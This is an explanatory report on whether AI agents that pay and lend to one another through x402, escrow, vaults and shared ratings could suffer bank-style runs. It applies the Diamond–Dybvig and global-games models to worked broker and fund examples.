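# Runs and sudden trust collapse in markets of AI agents

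## What a run is and how AI agents come to depend on one another

A run happens when many parties withdraw at once because each expects the others to withdraw. In the familiar case of a bank run, the bank has lent out most of what its depositors brought in, so it can repay any one of them on demand but not all of them at once. A rumour that others are withdrawing is therefore reason enough to withdraw too, even if the bank has never made a bad loan.

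An AI agent is software built on an AI model or learning algorithm that acts for someone, for example by making payments. Since 2025 agents have been buying data, computing power and sometimes one another's services, usually without a person approving each purchase. Some leave money on deposit with the agents they deal with, or do work before they are paid. As with banks, this raises the question of whether agents that are each honest and working as intended can cause one another to fail.

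### A broker and ten clients

Suppose a broker agent buys computing time in bulk and resells it to ten client agents. Each client has paid in $100 and may ask for it back at any time. The broker keeps $400 of the $1,000 in cash and has put the other $600 into a computing contract that will be worth $720 at the end of the month. If the broker cancels any part of the contract early, it gets back half of what it paid for that part. A client that waits until the end of the month receives $110 worth of service. If all ten wait, the broker will have $1,120 to cover the $1,100 it owes them.

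Each client acts for a principal, the person or organisation behind an agent. One principal might be a small publisher whose agent buys transcription. The publisher's agent extends trust by leaving $100 with the broker. Trust here means committing resources to something whose outcome depends on others cooperating. The broker is a sound agent, meaning that it is honest, works as intended and can meet all its obligations if its partners do not leave early.

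If all ten clients ask for their money on the same morning, the broker pays four from cash, cancels the contract for $300 and pays three more. The last three get nothing, so the rush to withdraw causes the loss that the clients feared. When the fifth request comes in, the broker is in a liquidity failure, meaning that it cannot pay at once even though its assets would cover all its debts if held to maturity. Once it has cancelled the whole contract, it is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than its assets are worth, because it has raised only $700 against the $1,000 it owed that morning.

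Other failures can leave the same broker without money and look identical from outside. In a fraud, the broker's operator secretly sends the $600 to itself. A faulty agent might misread an invoice and pay it twice. Or the computing supplier might go bankrupt, making the contract worthless, and an honest, well-built broker would pass the loss on to its clients. A run differs from these three failures because everyone would have got their money if nobody had left early. In the other cases, the money was gone before the first client left, so lending the broker cash would only delay the loss. The cases do mix in practice, since news of a fraud at one broker can start a run on an honest one that resembles it.

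The remaining vocabulary comes from economics and market regulation.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | A situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, and matching choices sustain one another | A client does best to stay if the other nine stay, and to leave if they leave. |
| Strategic complementarity | The property that leaving becomes more attractive the more others leave | A client that ignores one departure has better reason to go after six. |
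| Global game | A coordination game in which each player sees a slightly different private signal of the true conditions | Each client estimates the value of the broker's contract from its own imperfect price feed. |
| Tipping point | The level of conditions, or of others' exits, past which leaving is the better choice | The clients tolerate a small fall in the contract's value, but one cent more sends them all out. |
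| Hysteresis | The need for conditions to improve well past the point of collapse before trust returns | Clients that left when computing prices fell by a tenth stay away after prices have recovered that tenth. |
| Backstop | A promise by a third party to lend or pay if a market participant runs short | A wallet company agrees to lend the broker $600 against its contract. |
| Commitment | An enforced promise not to withdraw for a stated time | A client locks its $100 for thirty days in a program that will not release it sooner. |
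| Circuit breaker | A rule that automatically slows or stops trading or withdrawals when a set limit is crossed | The broker's code pauses refunds for an hour once three clients ask within a minute. |

### How agents pay

The principal usually sets a budget and leaves the spending to the agent. A developer loads the agent's wallet with stablecoins, crypto tokens pegged to a currency, and the agent spends them as it works. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis on how quickly this has become routine. In late 2025 the median new wallet waited 73 days after its first deposit before paying for anything. By the third quarter of 2026 the median wait was 18 minutes.

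Much of this spending goes through x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a status code that web engineers had defined long before and left almost unused. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, and Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a report from the analytics firm TRM Labs, describe the same sequence:

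1. The agent requests something from a server, such as one database query.
2. The server returns code 402 with a price and payment terms.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that sum and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that relays payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers the result.

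The buyer needs no account with the seller, and payments can be tiny. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a mean payment of 5.5 cents on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic, in *The Web4 Agent Economy*. They note that the payment company Stripe's standard US card rate is 2.9% plus 30 cents.

Paying this way is much like paying cash. The buyer and seller depend on each other for a few seconds, and the buyer has no deposit to rush to withdraw. Payment can still fail in that time. Jin and colleagues found developers reporting servers that delivered the work and then failed to collect payment. But that is a fault in one agent, and it gives other buyers no reason to flee.

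The card networks and their partners focus more on proving that a person gave permission. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* compares several schemes. Google's AP2 uses signed mandates that set a maximum price, a time window and the kinds of action allowed. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent keeps a tamper-resistant record for later checking purchases against what the user authorised. Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect adds spending controls and authentication. In each case one human decision covers many purchases. A shop that takes a card also relies mainly on the card network and the buyer's bank, so it has little reason to worry about what other shops think of the agent.

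The two families are starting to merge. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard tool that a granola bar maker uses to give an agent $400 to build and run an advertising campaign. The agent buys images, music and a script for the campaign. Mastercard built the tool on x402, which can carry card payments as well as stablecoins.

### Where agents rely on one another

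A run needs a claim that many parties can call in at once, so the places to look for one are where money or work is waiting.

One example is the wallet platform, a company that holds wallets for many customers' agents. Ling and colleagues point out that these companies commonly top up all the wallets from a single treasury. As long as the treasury keeps all its money in cash, a rush of withdrawals can cause delays but no losses. If the platform lends some of that money out, it has the same balance sheet as the broker.

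Agents also come to depend on one another through running tabs. The Machine Payments Protocol, an alternative to x402 from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, offers these as "sessions". According to Dune, a blockchain data firm, an agent authorises a spending limit at the start of a session and then streams small payments without a blockchain transaction for each call. The relationship lasts longer than one request, and a seller that has turned away other work to serve the agent is harmed if the agent suddenly leaves.

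Escrow, by contrast, removes much of the reason to run, because a neutral holder keeps the money until the job is done and neither side can take it back early. OpenZeppelin (2026) lists a proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, for escrow in jobs between agents. On another blockchain, Cardano, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running tally of agent activity, counted 17,831 escrows between agents from June 2025 to late October 2026, with 156 still open. However, escrow ties up money that the seller could otherwise have used to do the job.

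The largest sums are in vaults, which are pooled funds on a blockchain that take deposits and invest them. ASPERN found automated trading in 344 vaults holding a total of $4.49 billion. That total doesn't measure how much money AI controls, because none of these vaults is declared to be software-run and automated trading can mean a simple script. Vaults that are declared software-run, or that sit on a venue built for software, held only about $927,000. Still, a pool of withdrawable deposits invested in assets that are slower to sell is the classic setting for a run, and the sums in vaults are far larger than any in agent payments.

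Agents also share dependencies that none of them chose individually. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value settled in one stablecoin, USDC, so doubts about its issuer, Circle, would reach nearly every agent on these networks at once. Agents also share ratings through a registry standard called ERC-8004 (or EIP-8004), which lets them publish an identity and collect feedback that others can read before dealing with them. By late October 2026, ASPERN had read 817,827 ratings, 38% of them written by ten addresses. Of the 167,641 rated agents, 149,311 had only one rater. Scores from so few raters are weak evidence of whether an agent is sound, but they could still set off a run if many clients consult the same score and each knows that the others do.

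Hodge observes that when an agent signs a transaction and a facilitator broadcasts it, there is no place for a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue. The same is true when an agent withdraws its balance, so no person is there to stop the withdrawal either.

### How much trade there is

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Ishtiaque (2026) puts the total at 138.5 million. Grigera Naón reports that over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. TRM Labs counted 198.9 million settlements worth about $52.7 million since May 2025.

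Most of the gap between those totals comes from which blockchains were counted. TRM included Solana and Polygon. Ling and colleagues measured two chains separately up to 23 June 2026 and found 136.7 million settlements on Base and 49.5 million on Solana, which together come near TRM's figure. Different counting rules explain some of the rest. Jin and colleagues counted another 11.6 million settlements on Base in a thirty-day window ending around the start of August. Chainalysis's total at the end of September is lower than the sum of these two Base counts, so Chainalysis must have left something out, perhaps some of the payments that wallets make to themselves.

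The rules matter even more for dollar values, because nothing on the blockchain labels a transfer as x402. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that had a particular authorisation record and a facilitator from a public list, which gave $44.1 million. Dropping the list raises the figure to $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that ever relayed such a payment gives more than $42 billion, but nearly all of that is unrelated business. Bitquery, another data firm, took a broad approach and found $2.6 billion in August 2026 alone, but almost nine-tenths of that passed through a single contract that moves funds between blockchains. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* took a narrow approach and put adjusted volume at $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions.

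It is harder to tell how much of this comes from AI agents, because a scheduled script leaves the same trace as an agent. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which cut the $52.7 million to $25.62 million. He then applied a permissive test, which accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount, and a strict test, which also required activity sustained over months, plus either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened value passed, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that the true share may be higher, because an agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price fails both tests.

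Ling and colleagues found a similar pattern by tracing payments. In 21% of settlements on Base, the payer paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop, and three wallets made 27 million such payments in a single campaign in November 2025. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Some of those clusters may be wallet platforms doing ordinary bookkeeping for real customers, so the combined 85% is not the share of payments that were fake. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) likewise stresses that the classification does not establish anyone's intent. But the 85% does mean that the headline count is a very poor guide to how many independent parties are trading.

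Trade between agents, rather than between agents and ordinary sellers of data and software, is smaller still. ASPERN counts 413,569 agent-to-agent jobs on Base and puts the all-time amount settled between agents at $1.0 million. This is about 2% of TRM's total, though the comparison is rough because the two cover different networks. The payment graph also suggests that agents trade little with one another. Ling and colleagues describe it as a set of separate stars, each a hub with many payers that deal with almost nobody else. Money hardly ever flows back along a link, few recipients pass it on, and a typical pair of large hubs has no payers in common.

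In a market of that shape, distrust would have few payment links to spread through, and many of the hubs could not suffer a run because the hub and its payers appear to belong to the same operator. A star whose payers are independent has the same structure as the broker and its ten clients. There are early signs of such intermediaries. Hodge found that x402 commerce on Base concentrated in a single payment contract during the first half of 2026, and that when spending on AI services picked up again in the middle of the year, it came through a router that handles payments for agents. Whether a hub like that could suffer a run depends on whether it holds its users' money and what it does with the money while holding it.

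## Finding where a run could start

A hub that holds other agents' money is exposed to a run only if certain other conditions are also met. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) sets out those conditions in a model that is the usual starting point for explaining how a healthy bank can fail. The model yields four questions to ask about any arrangement between agents.

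### The Diamond and Dybvig model

The model has three dates. At date 0 people deposit money with a bank, which invests it in a project that pays off at date 2. The bank can stop the project at date 1, but then it gets back only what it put in. At date 1 some depositors find that they need their money immediately, while the others can wait. Only the depositor knows which group she is in, so the bank cannot reserve early payment for those who need it. Instead it promises a fixed sum to anyone who withdraws at date 1 and pays in order of arrival until the money runs out. Depositors who wait until date 2 share what remains.

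*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a version with numbers. A hundred people deposit $1 each, and 25 of them will need their money early. The bank invests the deposits in a project that turns each dollar into $2 by date 2, and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws at date 1. If only the 25 withdraw, the bank takes $32 out of the project to pay them, and the other $68 grows to $136. Each of the 75 who waited then gets $1.81, which is more than the $1.28 they would have received by withdrawing early. But if everyone tries to withdraw at date 1, the bank runs out of money after paying 78 people, and anyone who waited gets nothing.

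If a fraction f of depositors withdraw at date 1, each one who waits receives R(1 − r₁f)/(1 − f), or nothing if that is negative. Here r₁ is the promised early payment and R is what a dollar in the project becomes by date 2. With Diamond's numbers, the amount from waiting falls below the early payment of $1.28 once f passes 0.5625, so a depositor who could wait will withdraw if she expects more than 56 of the hundred to do so.

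The model has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. In one, the patient depositors wait because they expect one another to wait, and in the other, everyone withdraws because everyone else is withdrawing. The model doesn't determine which will happen. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots could switch depositors from waiting to withdrawing. Diamond adds that the trigger must be something nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story could start a run even if many readers know it is wrong, since they may expect other readers to act on it.

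The project in the model carries no risk, so bad investments cannot cause the run. Diamond and Dybvig contrast this with an older view, taken from the economist Irving Fisher, that depositors run because the bank's assets no longer cover what it owes. Both kinds of run happen, and they need separate checks. An auditor can establish whether a broker's assets are good. The four questions below are for a broker that has already passed that audit.

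Diamond and Dybvig argue that people will deposit in a bank that could suffer a run if they think a run is unlikely enough, because a bank that doesn't suffer one leaves them better off than holding the project themselves. In their model the benefit comes from depositors' dislike of risk, which an AI agent may not share. But Diamond also describes an entrepreneur who doesn't mind risk and wants access to cash in case a very profitable opportunity turns up at date 1. With a one-in-four chance of an opportunity that returns 2.5 times the money, the bank's deposit is worth 2.16 to the entrepreneur, against 2.125 for the project held directly. A client agent that might suddenly find a cheap block of computing time is in the same position, so agents too have a reason to use arrangements like the broker's.

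### The broker's arithmetic

In a variation on the earlier example, the broker still owes each of its ten clients $100 on demand, but it now has $300 in cash and computing capacity that cost $700. The capacity will be worth $840 at the end of the month, but if the broker sells any of it today, it gets only 70% of what it paid. Clients that stay now divide whatever the broker has at the end of the month, instead of each receiving a fixed $110 of service.

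If all ten stay, the broker ends the month with $300 + $840 = $1,140, or $114 for each client. It owes $1,000, so it stays solvent all month as long as nobody runs.

If four clients leave, the broker pays three of them from cash and sells capacity that cost $100 ÷ 0.7 = $143 to pay the fourth. The remaining $557 of capacity grows by a fifth to $669, and the six clients that stayed get $111 each. If a fifth client leaves, the broker has to raise $200 by selling capacity that cost $286. The remaining $414 grows to $497, and the five that stayed get $99 each, slightly less than the $100 they would have got by leaving.

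| Other clients that leave | Capacity sold, at cost | Broker's assets at month end | A client that stays gets | A client that leaves too gets, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,140 | $114 | $100 |
| 3 | $0 | $840 | $120 | $100 |
| 4 | $143 | $669 | $111 | $100 |
| 5 | $286 | $497 | $99 | $100 |
| 6 | $429 | $326 | $81 | $100 |
| 7 | $571 | $154 | $51 | $99 |
| 8 | $700 | $0 | $0 | $88 |
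| 9 | $700 | $0 | $0 | $79 |

The first three departures help the clients that stay, because each leaver takes $100 of idle cash and gives up its share of the profit on the capacity. From the fourth departure on, every $100 the broker pays out uses up capacity that would have been worth $171 at the end of the month. A few exits use up the idle cash but are not in themselves a warning sign. Once three clients have left for ordinary reasons, such as a finished project, leaving is the better choice for a remaining client that expects only two more departures.

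If all ten ask for their money, the broker can raise $300 + $490 = $790. It pays seven clients in full, gives the eighth $90 and has nothing for the last two. Together, the clients get $350 less than if they had all stayed, even though the capacity was worth exactly what the broker said.

### Four questions

Changing the broker's terms one at a time shows that each condition behind this collapse is necessary. That gives four questions to ask about any arrangement, and a run is possible only if the answer to all four is yes.

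1. Does anyone owe something on demand? If the clients could collect only at the end of the month, they would get $114 each and have no early exits to fear.
2. Is early sale costly? If the broker could sell its capacity for the full $700, it could pay all ten clients at any time. A client that stayed while the other nine left would end up with $120.
3. Do the first to leave do better? If leaving early meant taking a fair share of the loss from early sale, nobody would gain by being first.
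4. Can they leave freely? If the clients had agreed to stay for the month and could not break the agreement, expecting others to panic would give them nothing to act on.

For the second question, Diamond and Dybvig's condition is that a run is possible when the face value of a bank's deposits is larger than what the bank would get by liquidating everything. The broker owes $1,000 on demand and could raise $790 today, so it is $210 short. If the operator added $210 of its own cash, the broker could pay everyone. The calculation has to use today's sale price for the capacity, because a balance sheet that lists it at cost would hide the shortfall.

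The third question is easy to get wrong because a run can start even without a queue. Money and Banking's primer *Bank Runs and Panics* traces the "first-mover advantage" to paying depositors in full one after another. Suppose instead that the broker collects requests until noon and splits its money equally among everyone who asked. If all ten clients ask, each gets $79. A client that expects the other nine to ask will still ask too, because it would get nothing by staying.

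A smaller promise does prevent a run. Suppose a client that leaves early gets only $79, its share of what the broker could raise today. A client that stays then gets at least $114 however many others leave, so it has no reason to join them. Diamond and Dybvig point out that a bank is safe from runs if it promises no more than its assets would fetch, but that it then gives depositors nothing they couldn't get by holding the assets themselves. A client with a sudden need for cash would lose $21 under the safer contract, and avoiding that loss may be why it used the broker.

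A small obstacle does not justify answering no to the fourth question. A $5 exit fee would deter a client that is merely nervous, but one that expects the other nine to leave would readily pay it.

### Pooled money

The broker is an example of a money pool, where many agents have claims on one fund. The first and fourth questions are usually quick to answer for a pool because the withdrawal terms are public. Answering the second requires knowing what the operator does with the money.

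Any run on Gateway, a payment service from USDC's issuer, Circle, would have to be a run on USDC itself. Circle's *How batched settlement works* explains that a buyer deposits USDC in a contract once and then signs payments against that balance. Sellers deliver immediately, and Gateway later settles many payments in a single blockchain transaction. Users can withdraw instantly on the same blockchain, so many agents could leave within seconds. But the contract holds the deposits as USDC and moves them only on a valid signature. Gateway has no long-term project to sell at a loss, and one buyer's withdrawal does not reduce what another can collect.

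Vaults are harder to judge. ASPERN examined 3,884 vaults holding $11.84 billion and found that $2.03 billion of it was in the vaults and not lent out. The cost of getting the rest back quickly depends on what each vault has invested in and who else holds the same investments. In the market for the cryptocurrency Monero, ASPERN found 28 vaults with 99% of their combined position on the same side. If they all had to close their positions in the same hour, they would compete for the same few buyers or sellers, and each would get a worse price than it would alone. An estimate like the broker's 70% is therefore too optimistic if it assumes that only one fund is selling.

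The exit price also matters. A vault that pays leavers their share of what its assets would sell for that day is similar to the $79 contract. If it pays them based on the assets' original cost or an old price, the clients that stay cover the difference.

### Short-term credit

Credit can create the same problem without deposits. Diamond and Dybvig describe a firm that uses very short loans to fund investments that are slow to pay off, so it depends on its lenders to keep renewing the loans. A lender that expects the others to refuse may do best to refuse too, even though the firm could repay everyone if they all renewed.

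Suppose a research agent owes five data suppliers $20 each, due tonight. A customer will pay $130 for the finished report on Friday, and any supplier that waits until then will get $22. The agent has $20 in cash and could sell the unfinished report tonight for $40. If all five suppliers wait, the agent can pay them all in full. If all five insist on payment tonight, three get their money and two get nothing. A supplier that expects the other four to insist should insist too, even though the customer is reliable and the report is going well.

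Debts due every evening are almost the same as debts payable on demand. Longer loans are safer in this respect, because the lender cannot leave before the term ends. Floe, a company that lends to agents, offers fixed terms from one day to a year, according to its documentation, *Agent Operators*. The agent's owner first puts up collateral, and Floe's software then borrows USDC automatically when the agent needs to make a payment. If the collateral covers the loan, the lender has little reason to care whether other lenders are leaving. A string of one-day loans without collateral would be much closer to the research agent's situation.

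Some lending to agents does rely on future income, but the sums are tiny. A service listed on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for agents, lends $1 to $5 at a time for x402 payments and expects agents to repay from later revenue. No wallet can owe more than $10, and the pool is capped at $1,000. Even if every loan defaulted on the same day, the loss would be about the size of the broker's deposits.

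### Accepting a rating, credential or token

Agents can also rely on one another without anyone owing money. A credential that proves who an agent acts for is useful only if other agents accept it, and the same is true of a rating or a payment token. Diamond and Dybvig note that bank runs resemble models of adoption, in which people can get stuck with a worse outcome because each waits for the others.

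Suppose two agents each decide whether to accept a new credential. If both accept, each gains 5. An agent that accepts while its partner refuses loses 3, for example because it has prepared a job that the partner won't take. An agent that refuses always gets 0. If p is the chance that the partner accepts, the average gain from accepting is 5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3, so an agent should accept only if it thinks p is above 3/8, or 37.5%. It is an equilibrium for both agents to accept, and also for both to refuse. A credential that works perfectly could therefore fall out of use because agents stopped expecting others to accept it.

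The same calculation works in a larger market if p is the share of agents that accept. A seller that takes payment in a token needs enough other sellers to take it afterwards. The four questions need some translation here, because no one owes anything and there is no fund to sell off:

- Can the others stop accepting at any moment?
- Does the work or token lose value if they do?
- Does an agent that stops early avoid the loss?
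- Is it free to stop?

The damage is also different, because once everyone refuses to trade, nobody loses the 3 any more, but every pair of agents gives up the gains from trading.

Ratings are a likely starting point for a collapse in trust because agents can react to them automatically. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a compulsory check before every payment, which blocks the payment if the seller's score is below a threshold. If a seller's score fell below that threshold, every agent that uses the check could therefore be stopped from paying that seller the next time it tried to buy.

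Such a score can be easy to change. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the ERC-8004 registry on three blockchains up to May 2026. They found that a single rating could move an agent's overall score, and that building or destroying a reputation typically cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as likely fake identities working together. t54's scoring is separate from the registry, so it may not have these weaknesses, but they show what could happen if agents paid only counterparties whose registry scores met a threshold.

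A mass exit after a bad rating is a run only when the exits themselves lower the score, or when agents leave because they expect others to. If a hundred agents each stop buying because the score fell, regardless of what the others do, they are reacting separately to the same news, and correcting the score would bring them back. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the term "signal-based propagation" for the mechanism in which exits lower the score. Many agents act on the same market or reputation signal, and each action feeds into what the next agent reads. The studies they cite alongside it concern poisoned tools and models, so the mechanism is plausible for ratings but still needs testing.

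Reid and colleagues also advise organisations to decide in advance when their agents should withdraw from a partner, for instance after anomalous behaviour. This is sensible for any one organisation, but if many choose the same rule, and a wave of departures counts as anomalous, the first few exits will trigger the rest. Someone checking a market for possible runs should therefore check what the agents' exit rules have in common, as well as what the agents own and owe.

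Payment tokens depend on both acceptance and pooled money. A seller takes USDC partly because other sellers take it and partly because Circle promises to exchange it for dollars. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists stablecoin exposure among the payment risks agents face, along with transfers to the wrong address, failed delivery and disputes. Of these risks, only stablecoin exposure is common to nearly every agent.

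### Does paying per request leave anything to run on?

Most of today's agent payments are arguably safe from runs. Under the two simplest schemes in x402's *Payment Schemes*, the buyer either pays a fixed price or authorises a maximum and pays for what it used. Either way, nobody owes anything once the seller has delivered, so the answer to the first of the four questions is no. The amounts are also small. Ling and colleagues matched the services advertised in Coinbase's catalogue to 811 recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4 in total.

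A buyer can still lose the price of a request because facilitators broadcast payments without checking that the seller has done the work (*A402*, 2026). Leaving before other buyers would not prevent that loss.

Sellers depend on their customers even if nobody owes them anything. A seller that rents servers in the expectation of steady custom may well close if its buyers disappear. But a buyer that hears others are leaving can keep buying until the service stops, and then switch. It has no reason to hurry, so expecting others to leave does not make it leave too. The exception is a buyer that has built its own product around the service and needs weeks to replace it. Even though it pays by the request, it has committed resources that depend on the other buyers staying.

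The argument therefore holds for pay-per-request trade on its own, apart from doubts about USDC. But settling every small payment separately is slow and expensive, so developers are adding other ways to pay, and the argument applies less well as they do.

Credit is one addition. In *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues propose a "deferred" payment scheme on behalf of Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. The buyer signs a promise to pay, the seller delivers, and they settle later, for example once a day. Cloudflare already bills this way in a trial where web crawlers pay for the pages they read. Deferral alone does not make a run possible, because a crawler with enough money could pay all its sellers at once. But an agent that needs tomorrow's income to pay today's sellers is in the same position as the research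 agent, and each seller that stops giving it credit makes the others less likely to be paid.

Prepaid balances are another place where a run could start. In *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*, Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues (2026) announced a scheme in which the buyer puts money in escrow and signs a running IOU as it uses the service. The seller collects later in bulk. According to x402's technical guide, *Batch Settlement*, the buyer's software by default deposits five times the maximum price of a request, so the deposit for a one-cent service is five cents. A buyer that wants its money back without the seller's help has to wait, for one day in the guide's examples. During the delay, the seller can claim what it has earned.

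For this design, the answer to the second and third questions is no. Each buyer has a separate channel, so other buyers' withdrawals cannot draw on its money, and nobody invests the escrow. Tempo's *MPP Sessions* describes the same kind of protection for the Machine Payments Protocol and compares it to a petrol pump that puts a hold on a card and then charges for the fuel. The danger would come if an operator merged the channels into one fund and lent it out. An operator might be tempted to do this if the balances became large, but it has little reason to with five-cent deposits.

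Shared ratings would matter most in combination with the other two. Circle's directory entry *bond.credit* describes a company building credit lines for agents based on scores. If many lenders relied on the same score, a fall in it could cut off an agent's credit from all of them at once. The agent might then miss payments it would otherwise have made, and its score would fall further. A lender that understood this would want to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, whatever it thought of the agent.

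Any of these changes can be invisible to the agents that depend on the arrangement. A wallet platform that keeps its customers' money in cash could start lending out 70% of it tomorrow, and its customers' agents would see the same balances and withdrawal terms as before. The four questions therefore need to be checked again whenever an operator changes what it does with the money.

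## Calculating the tipping point

The four questions show only whether a run is possible. A broker that could resell its capacity for 90% of cost could raise only $930 today against the $1,000 it owes, so it fails the same test as a broker that could get 70%. The first seems safer, but Diamond and Dybvig's model has the same two equilibria for both and doesn't measure how much safer it is.

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, point out that nobody can judge whether depositors are better off with the bank than without it unless they know how likely a run is. The same problem arises in comparing two refund policies for the broker if a run is possible, but not certain, under both.

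Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, trace multiple equilibria to two simplifying assumptions. The first is that everyone knows the true conditions and knows that the others know them. The second is that everyone is certain what the others will do. A global game drops both assumptions by giving each player a private signal about the conditions, and this small change is often enough to leave only one equilibrium.

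### One threshold instead of two outcomes

Morris and Shin start from an example by the economists Carlsson and van Damme, which also fits two clients of a broker. A client that leaves gets 0. A client that stays gets θ if the other stays and θ − 1 if the other leaves, where θ is the health of the broker. Whatever the other client does, staying is better if θ is above 1 and leaving is better if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, each client should do what the other does, so if both know θ exactly, they could both stay or both leave.

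Now suppose that each client sees θ with its own small error, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. A client whose signal is below 0 leaves. A client whose signal is 0.1 would gain by staying if the other stayed, but the other may well have seen a number below 0 and left. That risk makes leaving better for any signal up to about 0.15. But if both clients leave below 0.15, leaving is better up to about 0.25, and the next round of reasoning raises the threshold to 0.31. Similar reasoning works downwards from 1, where staying is certain. Both sequences of thresholds converge on 0.5, so each client leaves if its signal is below 0.5 and stays if it is above.

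The threshold stays at 0.5 no matter how small the errors are. Whenever θ is above 0, both clients would be better off if both stayed, so when θ is between 0 and 0.5, they leave a broker that would have served them well.

A shortcut to the threshold avoids all these rounds. If ten clients use the same cutoff and one client's signal is exactly at it, clients with lower signals leave and clients with higher signals stay, so the number of leavers depends on this client's rank among the ten. The client cannot infer its rank from its signal, so it should treat every number of other leavers from zero to nine as equally likely. If the cutoff is an equilibrium, staying and leaving must give this client the same average payoff across those ten cases.

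Clients further from the cutoff have a better idea of their rank, but Morris and Shin show that the same averaging leads them to the right choice. An agent therefore doesn't need to model the other agents' reasoning in detail. It can estimate the conditions, assume that any number of others might leave, and pick the action with the higher average payoff.

Goldstein and Pauzner applied this approach to Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank. In their version, a run happens when conditions fall below a threshold. Most runs are still panics, because the depositors would have stayed if they had expected the others to stay. Bad news causes these runs mainly by leading depositors to expect each other to withdraw. This explains how a run can follow a real setback and still destroy a bank that would have survived the setback alone.

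### A fund with fifty investors

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, gives a version that is easy to calculate. They adapted it from Chen, Goldstein and Jiang's model of mutual funds, and later had AI systems play the investors.

The fund has N investors with one share each. A of them are active, meaning that they choose today whether to redeem their share for $1 or stay. To pay out $1, the fund has to sell investments worth 1 + λ dollars, so λ measures how illiquid they are. Each dollar left in the fund grows to Rθ, where θ is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. If W investors redeem, one that stays receives:

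(N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W) × Rθ

Anand and colleagues set N = 50, A = 30, R = 2 and λ = 0.25. If nobody redeems, a share is eventually worth 2θ, which is less than $1 when θ is below 1/R = 0.50. Below that bound, everyone should redeem, whatever the others do.

The upper bound comes from the worst case for an investor that stays, in which the other 29 active investors all redeem. The fraction in the formula is then (50 − 36.25) / 21 = 0.655. Even in this case, staying pays at least $1 if 0.655 × 2θ is at least 1, which means θ is at least about 0.76. Above that bound, everyone should stay.

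To find the threshold between the two bounds, the investor at the cutoff treats every W from 0 to 29 as equally likely. Setting the average payoff from staying equal to $1 gives:

θ* = A / (R × the sum of (N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W) for W = 0 to A − 1)

The terms of the sum start at 1 when nobody else redeems and fall to 0.94 at ten redemptions, 0.83 at twenty and 0.655 at twenty-nine. The thirty terms add up to 26.23, so θ* = 30 / (2 × 26.23) = 0.572.

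| Strength of the economy (θ) | What the active investors do | Would the fund have paid at least $1 if all had stayed? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Leave | No |
| 0.50 to 0.57 | Leave | Yes: this is a run on a sound fund |
| 0.57 to 0.76 | Stay, though a run would be possible if they all knew θ exactly | Yes |
| Above 0.76 | Stay | Yes |

At θ = 0.55, for example, every share would grow to $1.10 if nobody redeemed. But averaged over every possible number of leavers, a share left in the fund pays only 96 cents, so the active investors take their $1. The fund has to promise a return of about 14% before they will stay. Anand and colleagues assume that every value of θ is equally likely, so the chance of a panic run is about 7%, on top of the 50% chance that leaving is justified.

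The danger of a panic run grows with illiquidity. The threshold is 0.61 when λ is 0.35, compared with 0.51 when λ is 0.05, which is barely above the point where leaving makes sense anyway. Better private information does not remove the range where panic runs occur, because the threshold does not depend on the size of the signal errors.

### The broker's tipping point

The same averaging applies to the broker with $300 in cash and capacity that cost $700. The client at the cutoff assigns each row of this table a one-in-ten probability.

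| Other clients that leave | Stay, 70% resale value | Leave, 70% | Stay, 90% resale value | Leave, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $114 | $100 | $114 | $100 |
| 1 | $116 | $100 | $116 | $100 |
| 2 | $118 | $100 | $118 | $100 |
| 3 | $120 | $100 | $120 | $100 |
| 4 | $111 | $100 | $118 | $100 |
| 5 | $99 | $100 | $115 | $100 |
| 6 | $81 | $100 | $110 | $100 |
| 7 | $51 | $99 | $102 | $100 |
| 8 | $0 | $88 | $87 | $100 |
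| 9 | $0 | $79 | $40 | $93 |
| **Average** | **$81** | **$97** | **$104** | **$99** |

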